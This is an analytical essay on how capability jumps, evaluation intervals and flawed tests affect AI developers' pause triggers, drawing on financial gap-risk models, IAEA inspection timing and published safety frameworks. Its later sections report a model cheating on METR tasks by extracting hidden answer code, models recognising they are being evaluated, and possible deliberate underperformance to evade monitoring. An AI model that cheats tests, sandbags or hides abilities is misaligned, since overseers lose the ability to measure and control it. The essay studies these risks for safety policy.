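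A more moderate possibility is that there are two kinds of jump, each with a thin tail. *Intra-Horizon Expected Shortfall and Risk Structure in Models with Jumps* (2020) studies mixtures like this for financial losses and separates the crossings caused by jumps according to jump type. Suppose 90 percent of capability jumps are routine, with a mean of 3 points, and 10 percent are breakthroughs, with a mean of 23. The overall mean is again 5. A 10-point buffer leaves a 10.6 percent chance of an overshoot past the danger level, and breakthroughs account for about 94 percent of that chance even though they come only once a decade.

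| Buffer | Exponential jumps | Routine jumps and breakthroughs | Heavy-tailed jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.3% | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| 10 points | 4.5% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| 17.5 points | 1.0% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Buffer needed for 1% | 17.5 points | 63 points | 162 points |

All three cases have the same average growth and jump share. At buffers of up to 17.5 points, the mixture and the heavy-tailed distribution give almost the same risk, yet the buffers needed to reduce the risk to 1 percent differ by about 100 points. A developer could know the risk at a practical buffer fairly well and still have little idea how much larger the buffer would have to be to reduce that risk much further.

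The 162-point figure assumes that jumps have no maximum size. Measured jumps may have one, either because the test has a maximum score or because any one advance can add only so much. If heavy-tailed jumps larger than 50 points are counted as exactly 50, a 10-point buffer leaves an 8.3 percent chance of overshooting it, and a buffer of about 37 points lowers that chance to 1 percent. A believable upper limit on jumps therefore allows a much smaller buffer, but the limit must apply to the dangerous capability itself. A test's maximum score is not enough, because a system's capability can keep growing after it reaches that score.

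The jump share sets a weaker limit that holds for any distribution of jump sizes. If growth starts far below the trigger, the chance of clearing the buffer cannot exceed the chance that a jump crosses the trigger. The rough calculation from Epoch's general index gave a jump share between 14 and 26 percent. That range would cap the chance of clearing the buffer for a trigger set on the index itself, but the jump share of a single dangerous skill can be much larger.

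### Gap risk in portfolio insurance

Investment funds use a rule with the same weakness. Constant proportion portfolio insurance is a way to guarantee that a fund never falls below a fixed value, called the floor. Jessen, in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance*, traces the idea to the economist Fischer Black. The manager calculates the cushion, which is the fund's value minus the floor, then holds a fixed multiple of it in shares and the rest of the fund in safe bonds.

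Suppose a fund is worth 100 dollars, has a floor of 80, and uses a multiplier of 4. The cushion is 20 dollars, so the manager holds four times that, 80 dollars, in shares and the other 20 in bonds. If shares fall by 10 percent, the fund loses 8 dollars and the cushion shrinks to 12. The manager then sells shares until 48 dollars' worth remain. As losses continue, the fund holds fewer shares. If prices move continuously and the manager trades continuously, the fund never reaches the floor.

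A sudden 30 percent fall at the start would cost the fund 24 dollars and leave it at 76, below the floor, before the manager could sell anything. Fund managers call this gap risk. *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices* (Cont and Tankov, 2007) shows that, apart from changes in interest rates, a fund breaks its floor only if shares suddenly fall by at least one divided by the multiplier, or 25 percent here. If such falls arrive at a constant rate r per year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − exp(−rT). The size of the cushion in dollars doesn't affect this chance, because the manager always holds shares in proportion to the cushion.

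Cont and Tankov point out a paradox that arises if prices are continuous. If shares are expected to return more than bonds, the manager can raise the fund's expected return without limit by choosing a higher multiplier, with no risk to the floor. Similarly, a developer that believed in continuous progress could move the trigger ever closer to the danger level to keep its systems in use for longer, and see no added risk. Both gains appear riskless because jumps are left out.

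Cont and Tankov fitted a jump-diffusion model to ten years of daily Microsoft and General Motors share prices. Under the fitted model, a manager willing to accept a 5 percent chance of breaking the floor within five years could use a multiplier of about 5.5 for Microsoft and 6 for General Motors. With those multipliers, a sudden drop of about 18 percent in Microsoft's share price, or 17 percent in General Motors', would break the floor.

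The two funds had similar chances of failure but very different losses. Microsoft shares had returned about 30 percent a year and General Motors shares roughly nothing, so the Microsoft fund would usually have grown before a crash and would hold far more shares when it came. With a multiplier of 5 and a three-year horizon, its expected loss if it failed was almost as large as the original investment. A long run without trouble could also make a jump in an AI developer's system more harmful, if more people and companies come to rely on the system beforehand. The overshoot formula leaves out this harm because it gives only the chance that a jump clears the buffer.

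Adding more noise to a model is a poor substitute for including jumps. *Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators* (2009) modeled a fund whose risky asset had 20 percent volatility (a measure of how much its price fluctuates) plus occasional jumps. Without the jumps, volatility had to be about 62 percent to produce the same gap risk, and even then the range of outcomes was quite different.

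A fund can also vary its multiplier as markets change, an approach that *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance* (2024) develops. A developer could similarly widen its buffer when progress seems to be entering a period of frequent jumps. This helps if jumps tend to come in recognisable periods. But Merton notes that if active periods arrive at random, nobody can systematically exploit the difference between active and quiet times. A developer would then have to keep the wide buffer all the time.

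The comparison with finance is imperfect. An insured fund sells shares steadily as it nears the floor, so a jump late in a decline hits a smaller holding. A simple pause rule looks worse in this respect because the developer leaves the system in full use until it reaches the trigger.

### Testing the assumptions

The calculation reduces capability to one number, but a system may have several dangerous capabilities, each with its own trigger. Suppose there are three, each with a 10-point buffer and independent jumps whose sizes are exponentially distributed. The chance that at least one capability jumps past its buffer when it first crosses its trigger is 1 − (1 − 0.045)^3, or about 13 percent. If a new training method raised all three at once, breaches would tend to coincide. The chance of any breach would be lower, but the developer might face several together. Danger can also come from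 a combination of skills. A system that is moderately good at finding software flaws and moderately good at working unsupervised might be dangerous while both scores are still below their triggers.

The assumption that jumps are independent may also be too favourable. One discovery often leads quickly to another, and two jumps in quick succession leave no time for a pause between them. If the jumps in the main example came in simultaneous pairs, one pair every two years on average, the chance of clearing a 10-point buffer would double to 9.0 percent, even though total growth and the jump share would stay the same.

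Jumps may also occur at particular levels of capability or computing power instead of at random times. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes one such mechanism from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that change abruptly when an input changes gradually. The system stays in a safe state while the input, which might be training compute, is below a critical value. Above that value, the safe state disappears and the system moves to a different one. If a developer's trigger measures an ability that appears in this way, every crossing of the trigger is a jump. If jump sizes are exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 points, a 10-point buffer would then fail 13.5 percent of the time instead of 4.5 percent.

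Perrier also argues that losses beyond such a threshold can have a heavy tail. The main theorem assumes that losses become arbitrarily large just above the critical value. That assumption fails in the note's own example, where the new state moves away from the old one only gradually, as the square root of the distance past the critical value. The note contains no data. It describes a way capability could jump, but is at most weak evidence that jumps in AI are heavy-tailed.

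The assumption that smooth growth is constant matters less. *First Passage through a Continuous Barrier* (2026) lets the growth rate depend on the current level, so that progress can speed up as capability rises. With exponential jumps, the overshoot when a jump crosses the trigger still follows the same exponential distribution, but the share of crossings made by jumps changes. If smooth growth had sped up to a steady 20 points a year well before the trigger, while the jumps stayed as they were, jumps would make one fifth of the crossings there and a 10-point buffer would fail 2.7 percent of the time. Faster smooth progress alone would therefore reduce this risk, at least under continuous checks, but the risk could easily rise if faster research also brought larger jumps.

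Uncertainty about the danger level either raises the developer's risk or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the developer believes that the buffer is 10 points, but the true distance is equally likely to be 5 or 15. The chance of overshooting the danger level is 12.3 percent in the first case and 1.7 percent in the second. The average is 7.0 percent, compared with the 4.5 percent that the developer calculated, even though the estimate of 10 points was right on average. The risk is higher because losing 5 points of buffer adds more risk than gaining 5 points removes. The true danger level could also lie below the trigger, in which case even smooth growth would make the system dangerous before any pause.

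The least certain input is the distribution of jump sizes, because nobody has measured it for any dangerous capability. Cont and Tankov found that exponential tails fitted daily returns quite well, but they had about 2,500 returns for each company, whereas Epoch's general index contains perhaps two clear jumps since 2023. Even ten jumps might not show whether the distribution is exponential or heavy-tailed. The chance that none of the ten exceeds 20 points is 83 percent for the exponential distribution and 66 percent for the heavy-tailed one. Someone who began with no preference and learned only that no jump had exceeded 20 points should end up about 56 percent confident in the exponential distribution. Yet a 1 percent risk requires a buffer of 17.5 points under the exponential distribution and 162 under the heavy-tailed one.

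Cont and Tankov had thousands of prices to work with, but they did not think a manager should necessarily rely on the fitted values, because the data came from a period with relatively few signs of jump risk. They suggested choosing the jump parameters as a stress test instead. A developer could do the same by naming the largest jump its buffer is meant to absorb and explaining why a larger one is unlikely. For example, to be sure of absorbing a 20-point jump from just below the trigger, it would need a buffer of at least 20 points. Outsiders could then compare the 20 points with the largest gains that new training methods have brought on the same test.

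## How often to evaluate

The calculations of jump risk assumed that a developer measures capability at every moment. In practice, evaluations come weeks or months apart. The length of that gap affects how far capability can rise between evaluations and how long a dangerous system stays in use before anyone acts. Testing more often reduces both, but it doesn't prevent a single jump from crossing the whole buffer or speed up a slow response.

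The interval matters mainly for monitors, since a gate tests a finished model before release.

### Growth before the next check

This section uses the main example from the jump calculations, with smooth growth of 10 points a year, one jump a year of exponentially distributed size averaging 5 points, and a 10-point buffer. Checks are still instant and error-free, but they now happen at regular intervals.

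The counting argument that gave the chance of a jump clearing the buffer also works here, with all the growth between two checks in place of a single jump. Let G be the growth in one interval and E an average. If growth began far below the trigger, the chance that capability is already past the danger level at the check that reveals the crossing is

P = E[max(G − B, 0)] / E[G].

With quarterly checks, G averages 3.75 points. In most quarters it is only the 2.5 points of smooth growth, but in a few it is far larger, and the average excess over 10 points is 0.33. Dividing 0.33 by 3.75 gives 8.8 percent. The table shows this percentage for other intervals. Its last column adds a month in which capability keeps growing while the developer studies the evaluation result and withdraws the system.

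| Interval between checks | Past the danger level at the check | Past it after one more month of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 15.1% | 19.6% |
| Three months | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| One month | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| One week | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| Continuous | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Going from quarterly to monthly checks removes 3.1 percentage points of risk, and going from monthly to weekly removes another 0.9. Checking more often than weekly can remove at most 0.3 more. The remaining 4.5 percent is the risk from single jumps.

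The extra risk under quarterly checks comes from growth that accumulates between checks. An 8-point jump cannot exceed a 10-point buffer by itself, but it can when combined with 2.5 points of smooth growth in the same quarter. Two or more jumps can also occur in one quarter. This happens in only 2.6 percent of quarters, but those quarters account for about a third of the breaches.

Without jumps, quarterly checks would be more than enough. If capability grew steadily by the same 15 points a year, it would rise by 3.75 points between checks, so a check would find it at most 3.75 points above the trigger. Even checks seven months apart would be enough, leaving a month for the response. A developer that looked only at average growth would therefore choose a much longer interval than the jumps allow.

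A wider buffer can substitute for more frequent tests. In the example, quarterly checks with a buffer of about 13.8 points are as safe as continuous checks with a buffer of 10. The additional 3.8 points are roughly one quarter's average growth. If each evaluation is expensive, lowering the trigger by that much may cost less than testing more often, but it means pausing earlier.

The speed of progress had no effect on the risk under continuous checks, but it does when there are gaps between checks. If smooth growth and the frequency of jumps both double, a quarter brings as much growth as six months did before, and the risk under quarterly checks rises from 8.8 to 15.1 percent. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, November 2026) reports that METR linked a near-doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic to help from AI. Such a speedup would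 call for testing about twice as often.

### Noise between checks

Random variation adds a little more overshoot. Continuous checks detect a noisy path exactly at the trigger, but with gaps between checks, the path has usually risen somewhat higher by the first check that finds it above the trigger.

Broadie, Glasserman and Kou calculated the size of this effect in 1997 for barrier options, contracts that lapse or take effect if a share price touches a set level. The standard formulas assumed continuous monitoring of the price, but in many real contracts only the daily close counts. They showed that the formulas remain accurate if one moves the barrier slightly further from the current price. On a scale measured in points, the shift is about 0.58 × σ × √Δ, where σ is the yearly noise and Δ is the interval between checks in years.

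With σ = 5, the shift is 1.5 points for quarterly checks, 0.8 for monthly checks and 0.4 for weekly ones. A developer that tests every quarter could allow for noise by setting its trigger 1.5 points lower. The approximation is most accurate when checks are frequent, so the quarterly figure is the roughest of the three.

The overshoot from noise is proportional to the square root of the time between tests, so a developer has to test four times as often to halve it, but only twice as often to halve the overshoot from smooth growth.

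### Time exposed after a crossing

When a jump takes a system past the danger level, the harm it can do depends on how long it stays in use afterward. On average, that time is the response lag plus half the interval between evaluations.

Suppose the state hazard of a system past the danger level is 1 percent a month and the response takes one month. The chance of catastrophe is then 2.5 percent with quarterly checks, 1.5 percent with monthly checks, and 1.1 percent with weekly checks. Continuous checks would still leave a 1.0 percent chance, all of it from the month the response takes.

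When the interval is shorter than twice the lag, the lag accounts for more than half of mean exposure. A developer that already tests weekly would reduce its mean exposure by about three days if it tested daily, but by more than three weeks if it cut its response time from a month to a week. That faster response would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 0.3 percent. With quarterly checks, it would lower the chance only to 1.7 percent, because the developer would still take six weeks on average to notice a jump.

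These percentages apply only to the minority of crossings that end past the danger level. If capability stays constant during the response, the overall chance that a crossing of the trigger leads to catastrophe is about 0.2 percent with quarterly checks and 0.05 percent with weekly ones. Weekly testing lowers that chance because fewer crossings reach the danger level unseen, and the dangerous period is shorter for those that do.

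Assuming a constant monthly hazard may overstate the benefit of shortening exposure. Ending access cannot undo some kinds of harm. An attacker who copies the weights in the first week keeps them, and someone who has already obtained usable instructions no longer needs the model. If most serious misuse happened soon after a capability appeared, shortening exposure from four months to two would prevent less than half of it.

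Evaluation itself accounts for part of the lag. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish comprehensive testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. If it decided the model needed stronger safeguards, it could block some responses or switch to a weaker model for one subject while it prepared them. These interim measures end some of the exposure before the safeguards are ready. But a company gains little from testing every week if it needs a month to interpret each result.

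Developers can use a simple test to decide when to run a thorough one. Anthropic (2023) suggested starting with a simple multiple-choice test and running a thorough evaluation only if the model did well on it. Developers could then run the simple test often and the thorough one less often. This works if the simple test picks up the same changes as the thorough one. In the simulated network attack, however, models with nearly equal scores on a general index got very different distances into the network, which suggests that a simple test could miss some changes.

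### Intervals measured in compute

Exposure accumulates steadily each month, but capability can increase at irregular intervals. A company may train nothing large for half a year and then multiply its training compute within weeks. Early safety policies therefore tied the timing of many tests to effective compute.

According to Anthropic's first policy, a developer cannot simply stop at a threshold because models come in discrete sizes, testing one mid-training takes effort, and a serious test may take a long time and require fine-tuning the model. Anthropic therefore relied on its fourfold interval and sixfold buffer so that training could continue safely during the tests.

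After a near miss, that leaves a factor of 1.5 between the next check and the danger level. The time this allows depends on the training run. Suppose the near miss comes on day 10 of a run that uses a constant number of chips. The model's compute has quadrupled by day 40, when the next test is due, and reaches the danger level, six times the day-10 amount, on day 60. The developer has 20 days to finish the test, make a decision and stop. If that takes a month, training continues for ten days past the danger level.

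If the near miss had come on day 20, the next test would have been due on day 80, and the developer would have had 40 days to finish it. At constant training speed, the time available for a test is always half the time the run has taken when the test begins. A month of testing therefore fits only if the run has already lasted at least two months. Otherwise the developer has to stop training while it tests.

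The arithmetic also assumes that effective compute captures everything that makes the model more capable. Suppose a model has reached 3.9 times the compute of the last check, so no test is due yet, and the team adds a post-training method that turns out to be worth a doubling of compute. The model is now equivalent to one with 7.8 times the compute, which exceeds a sixfold buffer. Any uncounted gain worth more than a factor of 1.5 can push the model past the buffer if it arrives just before a check.

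Anthropic also noted that a model tested partway through training may do worse than its compute suggests, because some slow or expensive fine-tuning hasn't happened yet. A test on day 40 may then show the model below the trigger when the finished version would be above it. Anthropic planned to fine-tune the model during training for the test, and relied on the buffer to cover any remaining gap.

Other developers chose different intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

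The running example allows a rough comparison, assuming that all three have the same sixfold buffer and that the example's 10-point buffer represents that factor of six. If effective compute also tracks smooth growth but does not reflect the jumps at all, it doubles in 4.6 months, quadruples in 9.3 months and grows sixfold in a year.

| Increase between checks | Growth left before the danger level after a near miss | Past the danger level at the check, with jumps |
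|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | 3x | 12% |
| 4x (Anthropic, 2023) | 1.5x | 24% |
| 6x (Google DeepMind, 2024) | none | 33% |

Without jumps, all three would find the crossing before capability passed the danger level, though a sixfold interval would leave no time to respond. With uncounted jumps, even under the doubling rule, capability would pass the danger level before the crossing was found in about one case in eight. The percentages depend on the invented growth rates, and OpenAI's rule would do better if the company recognised a breakthrough and tested straight away. Google DeepMind promised only an adequate buffer and did not adopt Anthropic's sixfold figure.

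In this example, Anthropic's calendar test, run every three months, would come well before a fourfold increase in compute and would cut the risk from 24 to 8.8 percent. Compute-based tests are more useful when training speeds up, because they then come sooner without a change to the schedule. A developer that uses both kinds is protected against fast growth it can measure and, to a lesser extent, against gains it can't measure.

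### How the policies have changed

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval between evaluations from three months to six. It wrote in its changelog that the shorter interval had pushed teams to evaluate often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods. In the running example, this change would raise the chance of finding capability already past the danger level from 8.8 to 15.1 percent.

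But a more accurate test can detect a crossing sooner even if it is run less often. Suppose a hurried quarterly test misses half of all crossings and a careful six-monthly test misses one in ten, with each miss independent of the last. The quarterly test would detect a crossing after 4.5 months on average, and the six-monthly test after 3.7. If the hurried test missed only a quarter of crossings, its average would fall to 2.5 months, and quarterly testing would be faster. Anthropic published no error rates for either kind of test, so outsiders cannot tell which case applied.

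Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision. It still saw a precise buffer as a goal, but considered the science of evaluations too immature to say how large one should be. Instead, it required its teams to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely available post-training methods, and to forecast informally how much results would improve before the next round of evaluations. The forecasts address steady growth between rounds, but the teams did not have to rule out surprising advances, which are the jumps in the calculations here.

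The 2025 text also explains why the company kept the calendar interval. Effective compute had by then become a measure of performance, which the company planned to track during pretraining (the main training run) on data from fields such as coding and science. A gain on this measure would bring the next full test forward even if it came from a better algorithm. The company had no such measure for later fine-tuning and other ways of bringing out a model's abilities, so it set an interval in months. A post-training advance like the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models could have waited up to six months for a full evaluation, though the policy allowed the officer in charge of it to order one sooner. The officer could also shorten the fourfold interval for a model just below a threshold.

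In February 2025, Google DeepMind explicitly tied its trigger to the testing interval. It replaced its fixed compute ratio with an alert threshold, a test result meant to flag that a model might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. This is a sensible way to set a trigger, but whether the alert comes in time depends on how much growth the developer plans for. In the running example, suppose a developer tests quarterly and puts the alert 3.75 points below the danger level, which is one quarter's average growth. The alert would always come in time if growth were smooth, but with jumps, capability would already be past the danger level at 27 percent of the checks that revealed it had crossed the alert threshold.

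OpenAI moved away from a fixed ratio too. Its April 2025 framework tied evaluations to new frontier models, significant changes in how the company deploys them, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, lets signatories choose when to run lighter tests during development, for example by time or training compute. Signatories must also generally update their safety reports to regulators at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They may skip an update in some cases, such as when the model and its risks have not changed.

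In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A model that entered internal use just after one report's cut-off date could wait about seven months to appear in the next. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model may pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. Exposure to those risks starts with the model's first use, but the policy doesn't limit the time between first use and that determination.

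In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve future ones. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate as a way to slow AI that improves itself. He uses six generations of models as an illustration, over which the waits would total only 12 weeks.

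A 14-day wait could still be useful as time for testing. It would delay one kind of internal use until some results were in, which would reduce exposure during the work that might produce the next jump. But it is only about half the month that Anthropic allowed for a full evaluation in 2025. Unless the company has become faster or starts testing well before training ends, the wait will end before the evaluation does. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow a month for tests and a month or more to act on the results.

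### Setting the interval by the time to harm

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes for signs that a state is diverting material to weapons, instead bases its intervals on the time a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. It uses this conversion time to set a timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should be able to detect that a bomb's worth of material has gone missing.

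| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The closer a material is to being usable in a weapon, the more often inspectors check it. But for the most dangerous category, the goal allows a month for detection, while a state could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts within ten days. The ten-day estimate leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon, which provides some extra margin.

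AI policies contain a few steps in this direction. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that more dangerous models might need tests at every doubling of effective compute, and the 2025 policy's shorter interval for models near a threshold follows the same logic. A developer that followed the IAEA more closely would estimate how long someone would need to turn its current model into a dangerous one, and test at shorter intervals than that.

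To cover the risk from stolen weights, a developer may need to evaluate a model every few days. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as already dangerous if further work costing less than 1 percent of its training cost could make it dangerous. For a 100-day training run, 1 percent is one day's work on the same chips, or ten days' work on a tenth of them. No developer could run a full evaluation that often, so the buffer has to cover these improvements from the start, as Anthropic's definition in effect required.

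Conversion times are also much easier to estimate for nuclear material because they depend on known chemistry and metalworking. Low-enriched uranium doesn't turn into plutonium between two inspections, but a new training method can move an AI model from the equivalent of the yearly category to the monthly one without warning. Better models also speed up the research that produces their successors, so an interval that is short enough today may be too long a year later.

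The same reasoning can limit how long the response takes. In 2023, Anthropic promised to fix newly discovered weaknesses in its more dangerous models promptly, for instance within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. If a developer applied that standard to the whole period from crossing the threshold to withdrawing the model, and an attacker would need at least eight months of the model's help to build a weapon, the developer would have four months. Quarterly checks and a one-month response would just meet that limit in the worst case. If the attacker needed only four months, the developer would have two, and would need monthly checks with the same response time. A cyberattack may take only hours or days, less than any of these policies allows for a single evaluation, so the developer has to rely on the buffer and on testing before use to prevent that kind of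 harm.

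## When the evaluation itself is wrong

The calculations so far assume that every check shows what a model can do. Real evaluations can score a dangerous model too low, which keeps it in use, or a harmless model too high, which stops its use. A change in the test can also raise a score when the model hasn't changed, and on a chart of scores this looks just like a jump in capability.

### One model, two harnesses

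GPT-6 Astra, for example, received two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, under two different harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write for itself. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

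The headline scores also come from different reasoning efforts, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 98.6 percent in the adapter at the maximum setting, and 54.8 and 99.9 percent at the "high" setting. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, well above its best result in the standard harness. Across all settings and both harnesses, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 percent.

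OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the testers let it keep its reasoning and condense old material. OpenAI stood to benefit from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own later results with Astra were consistent with this effect.

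TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports of Astra's launch, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gain is 54.9 points instead of 92.1. A developer that changed harnesses between two checks could make the same mistake and record a much larger jump than the real one.

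A pause rule should normally use the higher score. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare different companies' models under equal conditions, but a pause rule should depend on what people could do with the model. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so a test without them understated what the model could do for ordinary users. A better harness or other new tool invented after release is a real gain for users, so the buffer has to leave room for it.

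Changing the tasks can also change the scores. When METR (2026) adopted a new set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. METR calculated from the new tasks that time horizons double every 131 days. At that rate, a 55 percent increase equals almost three months of progress. A developer whose pause trigger is a time horizon in hours would need to retest some old models after such a change and adjust the trigger to match.

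### What counts as a success

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

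METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. A developer that had set its pause trigger at 40 hours, a normal working week, would continue deployment under the first scoring rule and pause under the other two. The statistical uncertainty is also large, with METR's 95 percent interval running from 5 to 40 hours for the 11.3-hour estimate and from 13 to 11,400 hours for the 71-hour estimate.

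Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. A result of 270 hours would be an enormous jump. The two figures differ by a factor of 24, or about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

The right way to score cheating depends on the danger being tested for. A model that steals the answer to a research task has not shown that it can do the research, so counting the attempt as a success may overstate its ability. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, since the model might have managed the work honestly if it had tried. If the danger is hacking, breaking through a test's restrictions is evidence of a relevant skill.

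METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The other scores are useful evidence, though OpenAI supplied them. The trend is weaker evidence against a jump in capability, because a jump would depart from it.

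Refusals raise the same scoring problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63 percent, below the expert score of 80 percent that OpenAI uses as a threshold, but it had declined to answer many questions fully. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90 percent.

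Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial refusals, and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that ran separate tests on Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give a score here of 38 out of 44, or 86 percent.

| Treatment of cheating or refusals | Sol's time horizon | Astra's score on the biology test |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 63% |
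| Leave out | 71 hours | 86% |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | 90% |

OpenAI treats the highest biology score as a cautious upper bound. This makes sense because an attacker may get around the refusals. But the upper bound also rises when a developer trains a model to refuse more questions it would have got wrong. OpenAI attributed very large jumps in some of its biology scores mostly to safety training, not to new ability. A developer can avoid the problem by testing a version of the model without refusal training, as OpenAI did for its more demanding biology tests.

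### Missed crossings

Suppose that capability has passed the trigger and that each later check has probability d of detecting this. It takes an average of 1/d checks to detect the crossing. The first check comes half an interval after the crossing, on average, and each further check adds a whole interval, so

mean delay = Δ × (1/d − 1/2),

where Δ is the interval between checks. With quarterly checks, d = 0.5 gives the 4.5 months of the hurried test in the earlier example, while d = 0.9 gives 1.8 months. Some delays are much longer than the average: at d = 0.5, about 6 percent of crossings would escape four checks in a row.

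The formula assumes that misses are independent, so failing to detect the crossing in March does not change the chance of missing it in June. That is reasonable if the miss was bad luck, for instance because the testers made only a few attempts at each task, but wrong if the test has a blind spot that causes the same miss every time.

Suppose the test can never detect 20 percent of crossings and has a 62.5 percent chance of detecting each of the others at every check. The first check still detects half of all crossings, as before. After four checks, though, 22 percent remain undetected instead of 6 percent, and after eight checks 20 percent remain instead of 0.4 percent. The mean delay is now infinite, because even if the developer repeated this test every day, it would never detect that 20 percent, which only another kind of test could reveal.

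### Where blind spots come from

Weak elicitation is one cause of wrong evaluations. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. According to OpenAI, Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version without some of the browser's normal protections. The attack on the official release took another 12 hours. Testers who stopped after one day would have recorded a failure, and repeating the one-day test every week might well have produced the same result.

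A test can also be too easy. METR (2026) warned in its February progress report that even its enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated, with the best models close to the highest level the tasks could measure. If the trigger lies below that ceiling and the danger level above it, the developer can see that a model has crossed the trigger but not whether it has also reached the danger level. Astra scored 100 percent on one benchmark of software attacks at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so that benchmark could not measure any further gain.

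Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, ran Astra through six simulated situations and read its reasoning. OpenAI reports that, at one reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

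More realistic tests reduce this awareness but don't remove it. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 tasks that its staff had previously given to coding agents. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6 percent of them, and Sol's did in 2.8 percent. Models may recognise tests without mentioning it, so these percentages could be too low.

Both studies measured how models behave, whereas most pause rules depend on what models can do. A model that recognises a test of ability may still do its best, but if it deliberately underperforms, the result is misleading for a pause rule. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could underperform undetected in adversarial settings, where researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. That is not evidence that Astra does so on its own initiative.

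Deliberate underperformance would be an especially serious blind spot because it could affect many tests at once. A second test with better tools or harder tasks can correct for weak elicitation, but a model hiding an ability could deliberately fail that test too. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It added that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether this has happened, because the evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

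### False alarms

A false alarm is a result that causes a pause when capability is still below the trigger. More frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. If each check independently has a 1 percent chance of producing one, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 4 percent with quarterly checks (1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 0.04) and 41 percent with weekly checks.

How often a developer runs checks also affects how far it can trust an alarm. If capability crosses a trigger once every two years and the developer eventually detects each crossing, weekly checks produce about one false alarm for each genuine one, while quarterly checks produce about one for every twelve genuine alarms. When half of its alarms are false, a team may start to doubt the genuine ones.

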